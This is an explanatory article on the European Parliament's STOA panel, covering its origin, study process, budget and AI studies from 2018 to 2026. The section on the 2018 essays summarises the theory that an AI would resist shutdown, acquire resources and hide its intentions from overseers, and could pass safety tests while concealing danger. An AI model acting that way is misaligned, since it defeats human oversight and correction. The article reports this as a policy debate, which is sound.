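# The European Parliament's STOA panel and its studies on artificial intelligence

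## What STOA is and how it produces a study

The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, known as STOA, is a group of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that commissions research on new technologies for the whole Parliament. It began in 1987 as Science and Technology Options Assessment and has kept those initials. Most of its work is technology assessment, meaning research on the likely social, economic, legal and ethical effects of a technology. A STOA study usually ends with policy options, which are courses of action lawmakers could take. These options are not binding and are not the Parliament's position. According to STOA's *History and mission*, the panel made artificial intelligence (with "other disruptive technologies") one of its three thematic priorities in February 2020, alongside the Green Deal and quality of life.

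Most EU laws start as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, each amend the proposal, and it becomes law when both adopt the same text. Inside the Parliament, a committee does the detailed work, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the amendments and leads the negotiations. The Commission has specialists to write its proposals and ministers can rely on their ministries, but a member of the Parliament (MEP) has a small office. When a law is technical, many lobbyists are willing to explain the technology to MEPs.

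### Origin, members and staff

In October 1985 the Parliament adopted a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr, who wanted it to have its own advisers. He wrote that the needs of committees and political groups "can be met only by an autonomous technology assessment office". The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* quotes him; it comes from EPTA, the European network of bodies, including STOA, that do technology assessment (TA) for parliaments. The Parliament's Bureau (the president and vice-presidents, who run its internal affairs) agreed to the plan in June 1986, and an 18-month pilot began in March 1987. In September 1988 the Bureau made STOA permanent, on condition that it serve all the standing committees.

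STOA is less autonomous than Linkohr's phrase suggests, because politicians choose its topics and its staff belong to the Parliament's in-house European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS).

The panel has nearly doubled in size since 2004. Under that year's rules, summarised in CORDIS's *New rules for Parliament's scientific and technological options assessment unit*, it had 15 voting members: the vice-president responsible for STOA, four MEPs from the industry, research and energy committee, and two from each of five other committees. In October 2014, the environment committee's coordinators asked for four seats instead of two (STOA, 2014). New rules in 2015 provided for 24 members from eight committees. Kuljanic and Millar (2019) counted 25 members, and by the end of 2021 there were 27, from eleven committees.

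Sources differ on how many members the panel now has. STOA's own history page gives 27, from eleven committees. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, gives 28, from twelve committees. The entry was last modified in June 2026, and its wording is otherwise almost identical to that of STOA's page. The directory probably copied a newer version of that page, so 28 is the better guess.

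Committees nominate the panel's members for terms of two and a half years. On 24 October 2024 the panel re-elected Christian Ehler, a German MEP from the centre-right European People's Party, as chair. Lina Gálvez, a Spanish Socialist, became first vice-chair and Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian liberal, second vice-chair (Filote and Furman, 2024, *Linking tech, science & policy*). These three and Victor Negrescu, the Romanian vice-president of the Parliament responsible for STOA, form the STOA Bureau, which prepares the panel's meetings. Their mandate runs for the first half of the parliamentary term, until early 2027.

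The Scientific Foresight Unit, a small team within EPRS, does the daily work. At the end of 2021 the unit had a head, six officials, three assistants and a few trainees, plus five people who ran its media service, according to STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022).

### From proposal to publication

Any MEP or parliamentary committee may propose a study. The panel decides, usually on the STOA Bureau's recommendation, and can accept, modify, merge or reject what it receives. STOA's *Projects* page gives the four criteria from Article 6 of the panel's rules:

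- relevance to the Parliament's work
- scientific and technological interest
- strategic importance, including fit with the panel's priorities
- the availability of scientific evidence on the same subject

The last of these is presumably meant to stop the panel paying for work that somebody has already done. Requests come from both committees and individual MEPs. For example, the subcommittee on security and defence asked for a study of the technologies likely to shape the battlefield of 2040. In January 2024 the panel approved a proposal by Patrizia Toia, an MEP, for a foresight study on the EU's next research programme. One or two panel members then act as lead members for the project.

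Outside contractors write most of the studies. They can be universities, research institutes, laboratories, consultancies or individual researchers. For larger studies, STOA selects a pool of contractors for several years under a framework contract, then invites them to compete for each study. The framework contract signed in 2018 covered 18 contractors in five policy areas. For smaller studies, STOA negotiates directly with one candidate, which is quicker.

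STOA assigned the study *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* to the European Technology Assessment Group, a consortium of technology-assessment institutes led from Karlsruhe that has worked for STOA since 2005. STOA started the project in November 2020, with the MEPs Eva Kaili (then the panel's chair) and Ivo Hristov as lead members. In April 2021, during the project, the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and the researchers aimed many of their policy options at that proposal. STOA published the study in July 2021 with a short "options brief" for readers who wanted only the policy options. The panel heard a presentation of the study on 15 October.

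Philip Boucher, one of the unit's own officials, wrote the study of AI that STOA published in June 2020, so the work needed no tender or contractor. An in-house study uses little or none of the budget for outside expertise, but it takes up the time of one of the few people who also have to manage studies written by others.

Eight months from start to publication, as with deepfakes, is fast for a technology assessment. The annual report for 2021 has dates for several others:

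| Study | Started | Published | Months | Presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic communications and hybrid threats | Oct 2019 | Mar 2021 | 17 | Nov 2020 |
| Digital automation and the future of work | Sept 2019 | Jan 2021 | 16 | Feb 2021 |
| Online platforms: economic and societal effects | Feb 2020 | Mar 2021 | 13 | Mar 2021 |
| Liability of online platforms | Feb 2020 | Feb 2021 | 12 | no date given |
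| Technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield | July 2020 | July 2021 | 12 | June 2021 |
| Tackling deepfakes in European policy | Nov 2020 | July 2021 | 8 | Oct 2021 |

All six ran through the pandemic, which may have slowed them. MEPs sometimes hear about a study before it is published. The panel heard about the hybrid-threats study four months early, and STOA also takes interim results to committees when they become politically interesting.

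In 2021 STOA had a modest budget of up to €650,000 for outside expertise. It committed €428,120 of this to 17 projects, workshops, peer review and cooperation with other bodies. It commissioned two new studies under the framework contract for 41.2% of the committed money, or about €88,000 each, and fifteen through direct negotiation for 40.5%, or somewhat under €12,000 each. These averages are rough, since part of the money may have paid for workshops, but the gap is large enough to matter to a reader, because a "STOA study" can be a year's work by several institutes or a short commission to one expert.

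In 2021, peer review accounted for 0.3% of spending, about €1,300. The 2004 rules allowed the panel to pay outside scientists to vet a request before the call for tenders and to judge the finished study. Either STOA made very little use of that power that year, or the unit and the contractors' own teams did most of the checking. Quality control was still on the panel's agenda in January 2024, when members discussed open questions about new guidelines for conducting and publishing studies and then endorsed the guidelines, according to the minutes (STOA, 2024).

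### The foresight method

STOA distinguishes technology assessment, which deals with relatively well understood technologies, from scientific foresight, which explores how uncertain technologies might affect society over 20 to 50 years. Foresight is the newer and smaller branch, accounting for four of the 21 studies that STOA published in 2021. The panel decided to seek an explicit foresight role at the end of the 2009–2014 parliamentary term, and Van Woensel and Vrščaj (2015), two members of the unit, presented a six-step framework for foresight.

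The first two steps are to choose a topic that might disrupt society and to scan for trends around it. The third is a structured brainstorm. Van Woensel and Joseph (2017), in *Foresight*, describe how social scientists and other experts question technical specialists about possible impacts, with stakeholders present. To look beyond the effects they already know, the group considers the topic from each angle in a checklist called STEEPED, which stands for social, technological, economic, environmental, political, ethical and demographic. The result is usually a long list of hopes and fears, including what the method's designers call soft impacts, which are hard to measure or to attribute to anyone. Van Woensel and Vrščaj give the example of a driverless car taking a child to school alone, and ask who would be responsible for a security failure.

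Professional scenario writers then work these impacts into several imagined futures. Analysts use "legislative backcasting" to get from these scenarios to policy. They start from a scenario and work back to the laws in force today, looking for rules that would fail, block something useful or leave a gap. The European Parliament's *Evidence for policy-making*, a briefing on the method, compares this to a stress test. Finally, the team turns its findings into opportunities, challenges and options that an MEP can act on now.

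The first pilot dealt with cyber-physical systems, machines such as robots and driverless cars in which software controls physical parts. STOA used the scenarios to pick out the areas of law that needed early attention and published conclusions for seven areas. Van Woensel and Joseph credit the pilot with helping the legal affairs committee prepare the Parliament's resolution of February 2017, which called for EU rules on robotics.

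This seems a sound way to find neglected questions, but it is a weaker guide to priorities. STOA asks its foresight teams for the widest possible range of impacts, including unlikely ones, so MEPs learn what could happen but little about how likely it is. The scanning step also needs more people than the unit has. STOA's 2021 study *A framework for foresight intelligence* acknowledges that the panel lacked the working structure, staff and expertise for continuous scanning. For that study, STOA relied on Futures Platform, an outside service that combines AI tools with human analysts, to test whether scanning could become a regular activity.

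### Shorter papers, events and the media hub

Full studies are a minority of STOA's output. In 2021 it also published ten "What if" notes, short papers on how policy should respond to one possible development. They included *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* and *What if deepfakes made us doubt everything we see and hear?* The second appeared two months after the deepfakes study, and most MEPs were surely more likely to read the note than the study. The unit often turns the notes into podcasts, and it writes blog posts and makes videos about the studies.

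STOA's workshops bring MEPs together with researchers, officials and companies, and some of them launch a study. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave the keynote at a March 2021 workshop on the ethical governance of new technologies, which STOA held with three EU-funded research projects. STOA also holds an annual lecture. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, spoke in 2009, and Peter Higgs and François Englert spoke in 2012, the year before they won the Nobel Prize. Another STOA scheme pairs individual MEPs with scientists so that each learns how the other works. EPTA's table lists a fifth edition of the scheme in 2016.

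The European Science-Media Hub, part of the same unit, trains journalists, publishes interviews and a weekly review of science news, and promotes STOA's studies in plainer language. The panel also set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) in December 2019.

### Where the process can fail

A study that takes a year can still be ready in time to inform a law that takes longer, such as the AI Act, on which the Parliament needed more than two years to settle its position. But AI changes quickly, and a study's description of what AI systems can do may be out of date before it is published. STOA tries to address this with short notes, early presentations and direct contracts, which it defends as quicker to set up.

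However, direct contracts can leave STOA dependent on a single source of expertise. Fifteen of the 17 studies it launched in 2021 went to a candidate who faced no competitor. The unit's six officials could hardly write that many studies themselves, and they would struggle to check them all closely. The 2004 rules guarded against this dependence by requiring a contractor to form a team from several institutions in several member states. A large consortium can easily meet that requirement, but a contract worth about €12,000 is too small to support such a team.

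Well under half of the MEPs who signed up for the panel attended its January 2024 meeting, where the minutes list ten members as present. The meeting lasted an hour and a half and also covered an exhibition, the media hub and a visit from the head of the Commission's research centre. Early in 2014, STOA surveyed its 15 members and a sample of the Parliament's staff. The MEPs strongly agreed that they needed impartial scientific information and found STOA credible. They also saw room for improvement in the quality of the information and the format of the products, and above all in making STOA known to colleagues outside the panel.

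STOA studies set out policy options and generally leave the choice to politicians. The study on platform liability offered six, ranging from leaving the law unchanged to passing new legislation, and they were not mutually exclusive. This restraint makes sense because the panel's members come from rival parties, and a study that told them how to vote would alienate many of them. But such a wide range of options lets every side cite the study in its favour, and it is hard to show afterwards that the study changed anyone's mind. In its entry in the EPTA table, STOA acknowledges that impact is hard to measure, since legislation seldom cites studies and policy-makers draw on many sources. An objective test of impact was still a goal for the future.

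### Telling a STOA study from other Parliament papers

Other services of the Parliament publish papers on AI that look like STOA's, but the panel does not choose or approve them. Other units of EPRS write briefings that summarise a subject or follow a law through its stages. EPRS also examines the impact assessments attached to Commission proposals, in the same directorate as the unit that serves STOA. Separate policy departments commission studies for a single committee, often on a file that the committee is about to vote on.

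The European Parliament's website lists STOA separately from committee workshops, fact sheets and the Think Tank page. However, the Think Tank page includes papers from all the services, including STOA, and the C4AI web page mixes STOA's publications with those of other EPRS units. The EPRS logo therefore doesn't show whether a publication is STOA's. Readers can identify STOA's publications by the name "Panel for the Future of Science and Technology" on the cover.

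## What the studies before ChatGPT said about AI's ethics, risks and regulation

STOA's *AI Repository* (2022), a list of the Parliament's papers on AI, includes 17 STOA studies. Five came out in March and April 2019 and another four between March and June 2020. All 17 appeared before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The main studies deal with systems that sort, score or recognise people, and contain little about systems that generate text.

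### The 2018 dispute over whether to fear AI

In October 2017, at the request of the MEP María Teresa Giménez Barbat, STOA held a workshop on whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. According to STOA (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened it by arguing that human life is getting better and will probably continue to do so. Four other speakers then debated AI, and in March 2018 STOA published an essay by each of them. The catalogue entry for the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018) calls the essays "opinion pieces". Philip Boucher of the Scientific Foresight Unit wrote the introduction. In the official Spanish edition, Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, he explains that the essayists were free to choose their own arguments and style. The collection is therefore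 not a technology assessment and has no common set of policy options.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought AI's danger to humanity was a fantasy. AI "does not, and will never, have the general intelligence required", in STOA's (2017) summary of his talk. His essay supports this with three "laws". First, Bentley argued that intelligence grows only under pressure from new and varied problems. A police camera that reads number plates would not become cleverer even if it could rewrite its own software, because nothing would force it to. Second, intelligence needs a suitable structure for each kind of problem, so more computing power is not enough. He based this on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no algorithm beats all others on every problem. Third, engineers must test each improvement against everything the system should be able to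 do, and the number of cases grows exponentially. One feature with ten possible values gives ten kinds of object, two such features give 100, and a hundred give 10^100.

These arguments are weaker than they look. Companies that want more capable AI can supply the pressure themselves by setting it harder problems and rewarding success. The theorem averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, and it applies to human brains too. The need for testing limits how far people can trust a system more than it limits the system's capability, and a capable system that nobody has fully tested is a reason to worry. Bentley also wrote that no AI could use a single method to process speech, learn a complex video game and plan an investment strategy, among other tasks. General-purpose models now do all three, and developers achieved this largely by adding data and computing power.

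Bentley's practical advice was better. He wanted safety rules and certificates for each critical application, repeated tests for systems that keep learning, and new driving tests for people with driverless cars. He feared that alarm about science-fiction scenarios would distract lawmakers from this work.

In *Scaling Up Humanity*, Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at Oxford, defended "conditional optimism" about AI. He asked how good the future could be if developers solved the control problem (getting AI to pursue the goals people want without resisting human control) and governments dealt with misuse, reckless competition and the concentration of power. AI could speed up science and free people from work they don't want. His most original point is that it could also help rivals cooperate. Many agreements fail because neither side can check whether the other is complying, and Brundage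 thought AI could monitor compliance with agreements such as a nuclear weapons treaty. Encryption that lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it might limit abuses of this monitoring.

Brundage acknowledged that the same surveillance could keep a dictatorship in power. Timing is also a problem, because governments would need the better cooperation before they had the AI that would provide it.

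Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, worried about jobs and autonomous weapons, but he spent most of his essay on superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly surpasses people across the whole range of intelligence. He argued that evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking, and that a computer could in principle simulate a better one. He cited a survey of leading AI researchers whose median date for human-level AI was 2050. Because opinions varied so much, he thought it unwise to hold any firm belief about the date, including the belief that it was far off. He also rejected Bentley's claim that every problem needs its own algorithm, citing the human brain as a counterexample.

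Häggström then asked what a superintelligent AI would do. He used a theory from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which has two parts:

- Almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence (the orthogonality thesis). A superintelligent machine could want nothing except to make paperclips.
- Almost any final goal gives an AI reason to adopt certain intermediate goals (the instrumental convergence thesis). They include staying switched on, acquiring resources, improving itself, keeping its final goal unchanged, and hiding its intentions until nobody can stop it.

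At the workshop, Pinker had replied that developers who don't want a machine that would do anything to survive should not give it that goal. Häggström thought this missed the point, because a machine built to make paperclips has a reason to survive whether or not anyone programs it to. That seems right, but the theory assumes an AI that consistently pursues a fixed final goal. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question that nobody could settle in 2018, and Häggström himself said the theory was open to revision.

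Bentley expected people to shape AI to their needs, just as they have bred cats and dogs that don't intend to harm them. But if Häggström was right that an AI system could conceal that it was dangerous, such a system could pass the tests Bentley relied on.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, from the University of Mainz, told MEPs that the EU should draw up a European charter on AI immediately and start work on a global one, because research would otherwise move to countries with lax safety rules. He called for EU bans on research into offensive autonomous weapons and on research that might create artificial consciousness, since a conscious machine could suffer and be copied in enormous numbers. He also wanted the gains from AI to be shared fairly and a basic income to be carefully considered.

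The proposed ban on creating consciousness would be hard to apply because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Metzinger recognised this uncertainty and asked for research funding, but lawmakers would not know what the ban covered until that research succeeded. The AI Act contains no such ban, and it does not cover military AI.

Bentley quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who could not see why anyone would install AI on a large scale without a lot of tests. Metzinger's point about competition is also the best answer to Bentley, because a company or an army that fears losing a race has a reason to test less.

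Metzinger thought international cooperation very unlikely under current incentives, while Brundage knew of no reason why the political obstacles could not be overcome. This disagreement matters because pessimism about whether the world can agree not to build dangerous AI may be self-fulfilling, as Häggström (2024) later argued in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*. A competitor who expects the others to race has less reason to hold back. Häggström thought pessimism about the technical problem less harmful, since researchers will find that problem interesting anyway.

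Of the four, only Bentley denied that controlling advanced AI was a problem. Yet Giménez Barbat sided with him in the foreword and warned against legislating on problems that do not exist.

### Boucher's account of how AI works

Part of the trouble was that people used "AI" for very different things. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, Boucher (2019) pointed out that the term covers both self-replicating robots and tools for diagnosing cancer, but "the similarities end there". *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020) was the panel's main introduction to the subject. Boucher drew on existing research and his own training as an AI programmer, and sorted AI into three waves.

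In the first wave, which dominated from the 1950s to the 1990s, human experts wrote rules for a computer to follow. This works for calculating tax, where the rules are strict, but millions of rules could not capture what a doctor knows. In the second wave, machine learning, the computer finds its own rules in data. Boucher's example is an artificial neural network that decides whether a picture shows a cat. The network passes the pixels through layers of simple connected units and produces an answer. A training algorithm compares the answer with the correct label and adjusts the units to reduce the error, starting at the output and working back. Boucher compares this process to a hiker descending a mountain in fog, who can see one metre in each direction and always takes the steepest way down. The hiker may get stuck in a hollow, so engineers repeat the training from different starting points.

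Nobody writes the rules that a machine-learning algorithm learns in training, and they may not be the ones the engineers wanted. Boucher mentions an algorithm that seemed able to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to look for snow in the picture.

The speculative "third wave" includes systems that explain their own decisions, quantum computing, simulated evolution and digital copies of the human brain. To copy a brain, a computer would have to simulate about 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion connections in real time. Simulated evolution could select for intelligence directly, but creatures that never faced human problems might develop a kind of intelligence that people could not use. Boucher thought that artificial general intelligence, able to handle a wide range of problems, would need at least one "paradigm shift" and would probably remain speculation for many years. He also argued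 that concern about the future should not displace work on the harm AI was already doing.

His view on timing was similar to Bentley's, though more cautious. In a footnote he recalled Bostrom's 2014 prediction that an AI might beat the world champion at the board game Go within a decade, and noted that it took three years.

Boucher's timing has proved wrong. He wrote that AI's abilities do not generalise well to other tasks, and his section on machine-made text covers predictive typing, formulaic news reports and virtual assistants. A few weeks before the study came out, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could perform many tasks without separate training for each. Its successors are second-wave neural networks on a much larger scale, and they can learn a new task from a few examples. Boucher had expected that ability from a future wave, which might combine neural networks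 with hand-written rules.

### Who answers for an algorithm's decision

Boucher listed four ways in which AI lacks transparency. A neural network's calculations may be too complex for anyone to explain. A company may withhold information, for instance when it sends each shopper a discount based on an algorithm's estimate of what that shopper will pay. People may not know that they are dealing with a machine. And promoters of AI may talk about its uses in health but not in surveillance. Better technical explanations would help only with the first problem.

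Ansgar Koene and colleagues had already taken this wider view in *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (April 2019), which reviewed existing proposals for governing algorithms. They used "transparency" in a sense that can concern a system's data, goals, results and compliance with the rules, as well as its code. Accountability means accepting obligations, showing others that one has met them, and correcting failures. Publishing code does little for accountability if nobody has to act on what it reveals.

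Their main tool for public bodies was the algorithmic impact assessment, which they took from a proposal by the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. It would run roughly as follows:

1. The public body publishes its definition of an algorithmic system and discloses the purpose and scope of the one it plans to use.
2. It assesses the system for errors, bias and harm to the people affected, and publishes the results with a plan to reduce the harm.
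3. It explains how outside researchers can examine the system.
4. The public comments, and the body publishes a final version.
5. The body repeats the assessment at intervals, and people can challenge it if it fails to deal with the problems.

The weakness is that the body judges its own system and will usually want to go ahead with it, so much depends on whether the outside researchers get real access. Boucher noted that intellectual property protection can limit such investigations.

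Besides the assessments in the public sector, Koene and colleagues proposed three other policy options: public education with support for watchdogs and whistleblowers, a regulator for algorithmic decisions combined with legal liability, and a permanent global forum. The regulator would sort systems by risk and require a full assessment from companies only where the possible harm was severe and irreversible. Limiting assessments this way seems sensible, provided the regulator can recognise the dangerous systems in advance.

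### Data protection

Machine learning needs a lot of data, much of it about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits what organisations may do with such data. Boucher worried that a strong data protection culture might hold back European developers, although he thought forgoing some uses of AI could be justified. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (June 2020), the Italian legal scholar Giovanni Sartor analysed the regulation's text and found three points of tension between it and AI.

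Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one, but machine learning often gets its value from reuse. Sartor addressed this by separating the training of a model from its application. Training a model on many people's data to find general patterns resembles statistics, for which the GDPR allows reuse under safeguards. Applying the model to a particular person needs its own justification.

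Data minimisation requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, but AI models usually improve with more data. Sartor argued that organisations could often comply by making the data harder to connect to individuals, for example by replacing names with codes, instead of collecting less.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as refusing a loan. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions permitted by law. People can usually demand that a human review the decision, but it is unclear whether they can demand an explanation of their own case. Consent is a weak safeguard because, as Boucher observed, people routinely accept terms and conditions to get a service, and informed consent would require them to understand what the algorithm does.

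Sartor concluded that AI and the GDPR are compatible and that the law needed no major change, but that its vague wording left organisations unsure what they could do. His policy options were therefore mostly about guidance from data protection authorities and a broader public debate on which uses of AI to accept. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it leaves the hard cases for later. Companies have since trained language models on huge amounts of text from the web, much of it about identifiable people who were unaware of the training, and the comparison with statistics fits less well there. The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on AI models only in December 2024.

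### Ethics and bias

A system can comply with data protection law and still treat people unfairly. Boucher explained that removing ethnicity from the data does not solve this, because machine learning is good at finding substitutes for it, such as postcodes, languages and schools. If past employers discriminated, the algorithm learns to do the same. He doubted that AI could do more than help to repair biases that come from society. He also warned against fixing today's values too firmly in machines, since people in 2120 may find them as objectionable as people now find those of the 1920s.

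By 2020 governments, companies and professional bodies had written many ethical frameworks for AI. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence: Issues and initiatives* (March 2020), Eleanor Bird and colleagues from the University of the West of England reviewed the literature on AI's effects, from jobs to human psychology and the environment, and checked which of these the main frameworks covered. Their most useful finding is that the frameworks had little on how to share AI's benefits fairly, who bears responsibility, the exploitation of workers, AI's demand for energy, and its effects on human relationships. The lack of attention to energy looks more serious now than it did then. Because the study compared the frameworks' contents, it cannot show whether anyone follows them.

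Aimee van Wynsberghe tried to turn ethical principles into procedures in *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* (June 2020). She treated the introduction of AI into public services as an experiment on society. She wanted organisations to record their ethical decisions before using a system, so that an inspector or a court would have a record to check.

### The range of measures

Boucher's study lists more than 100 possible measures, grouped into seven themes each for regulation, technology and society. The regulatory themes include competition, liability, and the distribution of benefits and risks. The technological measures cover areas such as data quality and the choice of applications, and the social measures cover areas such as education, workplace diversity and the language people use about AI. The study also sets out larger choices for lawmakers, such as whether to write rules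 specifically for AI or update laws that apply to every technology, and whether to create new institutions or use existing ones.

A list this long helps a committee check whether it has forgotten something, but it doesn't help much with deciding what to do first. In his more pointed "key messages", Boucher advised policymakers to start from Europe's problems and ask whether AI could help, instead of perfecting a technology and then looking for a use. He also thought AI's promoters should promise less, because people could already see the threats to jobs and privacy, while the benefits for health and the environment were still hard to see.

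STOA's studies of single uses of AI could be more specific. The deepfakes study of July 2021 gave policy options for the technology, the maker of a fake video, its circulation, its target and its audience. The biometrics study of December 2021, *Person identification, human rights and ethical principles*, found a gap in EU law, which concentrated on the use of biometric data to identify people. A camera that guesses someone's mood or ethnic group can violate their rights without identifying them. In June 2022 Karim Lekadir and colleagues reviewed AI in healthcare. They described risks that included errors that injure patients, bias, misuse by poorly trained staff and uncertainty about who is responsible. Their proposals included an "AI passport", a standard record that would stay with a medical tool and describe how it was built, trained, tested and later monitored.

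## What STOA has said about generative AI since 2023

STOA's web page *AI-related activities* describes AI as "a perfect example of the need for scientific foresight". Such foresight is hard, and the panel's earlier studies largely missed the generative AI systems that soon made the field famous.

Since then STOA has mostly produced short notes and workshops. It appears to have commissioned only two full studies in which generative AI plays a large part. One, on citizens' participation in EU policy, came out in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The other, on open science, was due in August 2026. At the start of May 2026, five of the ten latest STOA publications on the European Parliament's website were "What if" notes, only one of which was about what generative AI can do. The ten also included a study of digital tools for lawmaking, for which researchers mapped 29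 tools, some of them AI-based, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Study examines digital tools to support legislative work in European countries*.

### First responses in 2023

García Higuera (2023), in *What if generative artificial intelligence became conscious?*, asked whether AI could become conscious and so behave unpredictably and unsafely. He noted that single neurons are not conscious, but a large enough network of them is. Ant colonies are also networks, but their links are weak. Human societies have stronger links, through language, and share what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called a collective consciousness. García Higuera thought that linked computers, each with its own data and rules, would resemble a society more than a brain, so he considered individual consciousness a remote prospect and worried more about mobs. A chatbot that learns from the internet picks up society's shared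 beliefs, including false ones, and may repeat them in a stronger form.

The argument shifts between two meanings of "consciousness". Durkheim meant beliefs that people hold in common, which have no bearing on whether a machine has experiences. The danger also doesn't require consciousness, since software can behave unpredictably without it. In STOA's 2018 essays, Metzinger had raised the harder question of whether a conscious machine could suffer, but García Higuera did not address it. He recommended linking AI regulation closely to rules on data and liability.

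On 7 November 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, STOA held a workshop on generative AI. García Higuera (2023) reported in *Generative AI* that Ivars Ijabs opened it by arguing that the EU's prosperity now depended on taking an active part in AI. Yordanka Ivanova, from the Commission, said AI was hard to regulate because a lasting law needs clear definitions, and lawmakers cannot always define a technology that is still emerging. Speakers on the second panel wanted both independent audits and investment in research.

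### Generative AI in science

STOA held a workshop on generative AI in research on 29 April 2025, and García Higuera (2025) summarised the speeches in *Generative AI and scientific development*. The officials talked mostly about getting more AI into European science, while several researchers worried about its effects on scientific publishing. Maria Cristina Russo described the Commission's efforts to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Francesca Campolongo, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, said that Europe was at the forefront of AI research but turned too little of it into innovation. Lex Bouter, from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, called for a focus on research integrity, and Elizabeth Gadd, from a coalition for reforming research assessment, wanted better ways of judging research.

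The two keynote speakers had given their views in more detail in the European Science-Media Hub's *Generative AI in science* (2025). Sonia Contera, a physicist at Oxford, said that about 15% of whatever generative AI produces is wrong and that the AI can't identify which part. No single figure can be right for every model and task, but her second point matters more, because a scientist who doesn't know where the errors are has to check everything. Serge Belongie, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, feared a flood of fake papers and invented data. Contera blamed a system that rewards scientists for publishing many papers, which AI now makes very easy. Researchers estimate that language models helped write at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

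There was less agreement on remedies. Under the Commission's guidelines, researchers should not use generative AI for sensitive work such as peer review, but Sebastián Ventura Soto, from the University of Córdoba, pointed out that AI could also help tackle the problems it causes. Belongie wanted European laboratories to have easier access to supercomputers. He also thought complete automation of research was "still science fiction".

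Lina Gálvez closed the workshop by announcing a STOA study on open science and how generative AI affects the exchange of knowledge. She said STOA would study this because the Commission was already promoting AI in science. The choice was sensible, since an institution promoting a technology has less reason to look for its side effects.

The research team, coordinated by Julia Priess-Buchheit of Kiel University, used the workshop as material for its study. Its *STOA Workshop Summary* sorts the speakers' concerns by the STEEPED checklist. Under "social" it lists faster publication, which leaves less time for criticism, and increasingly uniform scientific writing. Researchers may also come to read AI summaries of each other's work instead of interacting directly. The study's protocol, *Open Science and the Effects of Generative AI in Scientific Exchange*, combines a document review with a one-day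 foresight workshop for five to eight people, which can produce useful scenarios but is too small to represent Europe's researchers.

Priess-Buchheit described the results in the European Science-Media Hub's *Shaping the future of open science in Europe* (2026), shortly before the presentation to the panel planned for 9 July. The study names five priority risks, and she considered unequal access the most serious gap. AI can translate and summarise papers for almost anyone, but checking and reusing them takes skills and infrastructure that may be concentrated in a few places. Her main safeguard is traceability, meaning that researchers disclose the data, methods and tools behind a result and who is responsible for it. This would help honest researchers check each other's work but do less to stop businesses that sell fake papers, since they can invent the documentation too.

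### Elections and citizens' participation

STOA's other main subject has been democracy. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) collects contributions from 19 members of the network on AI in political campaigns, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. The Norwegian Board of Technology edited the report, and STOA wrote the chapter on the European Union.

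The chapter notes that deepfakes had appeared in election campaigns in Slovakia and Poland. It describes how generative AI could help people spread rumours that discourage voting, or target voters who decide at the last minute. Analysts saw more attempts at manipulation around the European elections of June 2024, but no major disruption. Based on similar evidence elsewhere, EPTA's editors thought it too early to call the fears exaggerated, because much AI-made content circulates in closed groups, but they also warned that talk of widespread disinformation could itself damage trust.

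STOA's chapter is less detached, with long passages that list and praise what the EU institutions have done, including an assurance that the effort to protect democracy will not cease. The most useful part is about the Parliament's own research service, which finished an internal project on AI in June 2024. Its staff expected generative AI to save a lot of time on summaries and replies to MEPs. They also listed the risks, including invented sources, outdated information, bias, and breaches of copyright or confidentiality. They recommended seeking access to GPT@JRC, the Joint Research Centre's platform for using language models with stronger data protection.

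Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *EU civic engagement*, their study of participation. They mapped 94 digital tools, examined 11 cases in depth and tested their conclusions with experts. They found that AI had not yet radically changed or improved participation. Most tools use it in the background to translate, summarise or group similar comments. Bådum and colleagues thought that AI might one day make large multilingual debates manageable, but that "for now the technology is not there". They finished the manuscript in January 2026, so this judgement may already need revising, at least for translation and summaries.

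The study's main conclusion depends much less on the state of the technology. Participation works only if institutions connect it to a real decision, have staff to process the contributions, and explain publicly what they did with them. Otherwise people feel ignored and lose trust. The first of the study's ten policy options therefore concerns how much influence citizens should have, and the ninth concerns AI.

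STOA discussed the findings at a workshop on 9 June 2026. Schröter (2026) reports in *Digital technology and artificial intelligence as a means of bringing institutions* that the MEP Brando Benifei, who was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, hoped AI could help citizens understand how the EU makes decisions and help institutions understand citizens. Bjørn Bedsted, a co-author of the study, replied that institutional conditions matter far more than tools. Peter Mechels, of the organisation Fedivariety, agreed, saying that without political commitment even the best platform was "democratic theatre". Marco Cappato, the founder of the campaign group Eumans, put more weight on technology. In Italy, campaigners for legal euthanasia had to collect signatures on paper in front of an official, and he thought democracy would become useless if it could not modernise such procedures.

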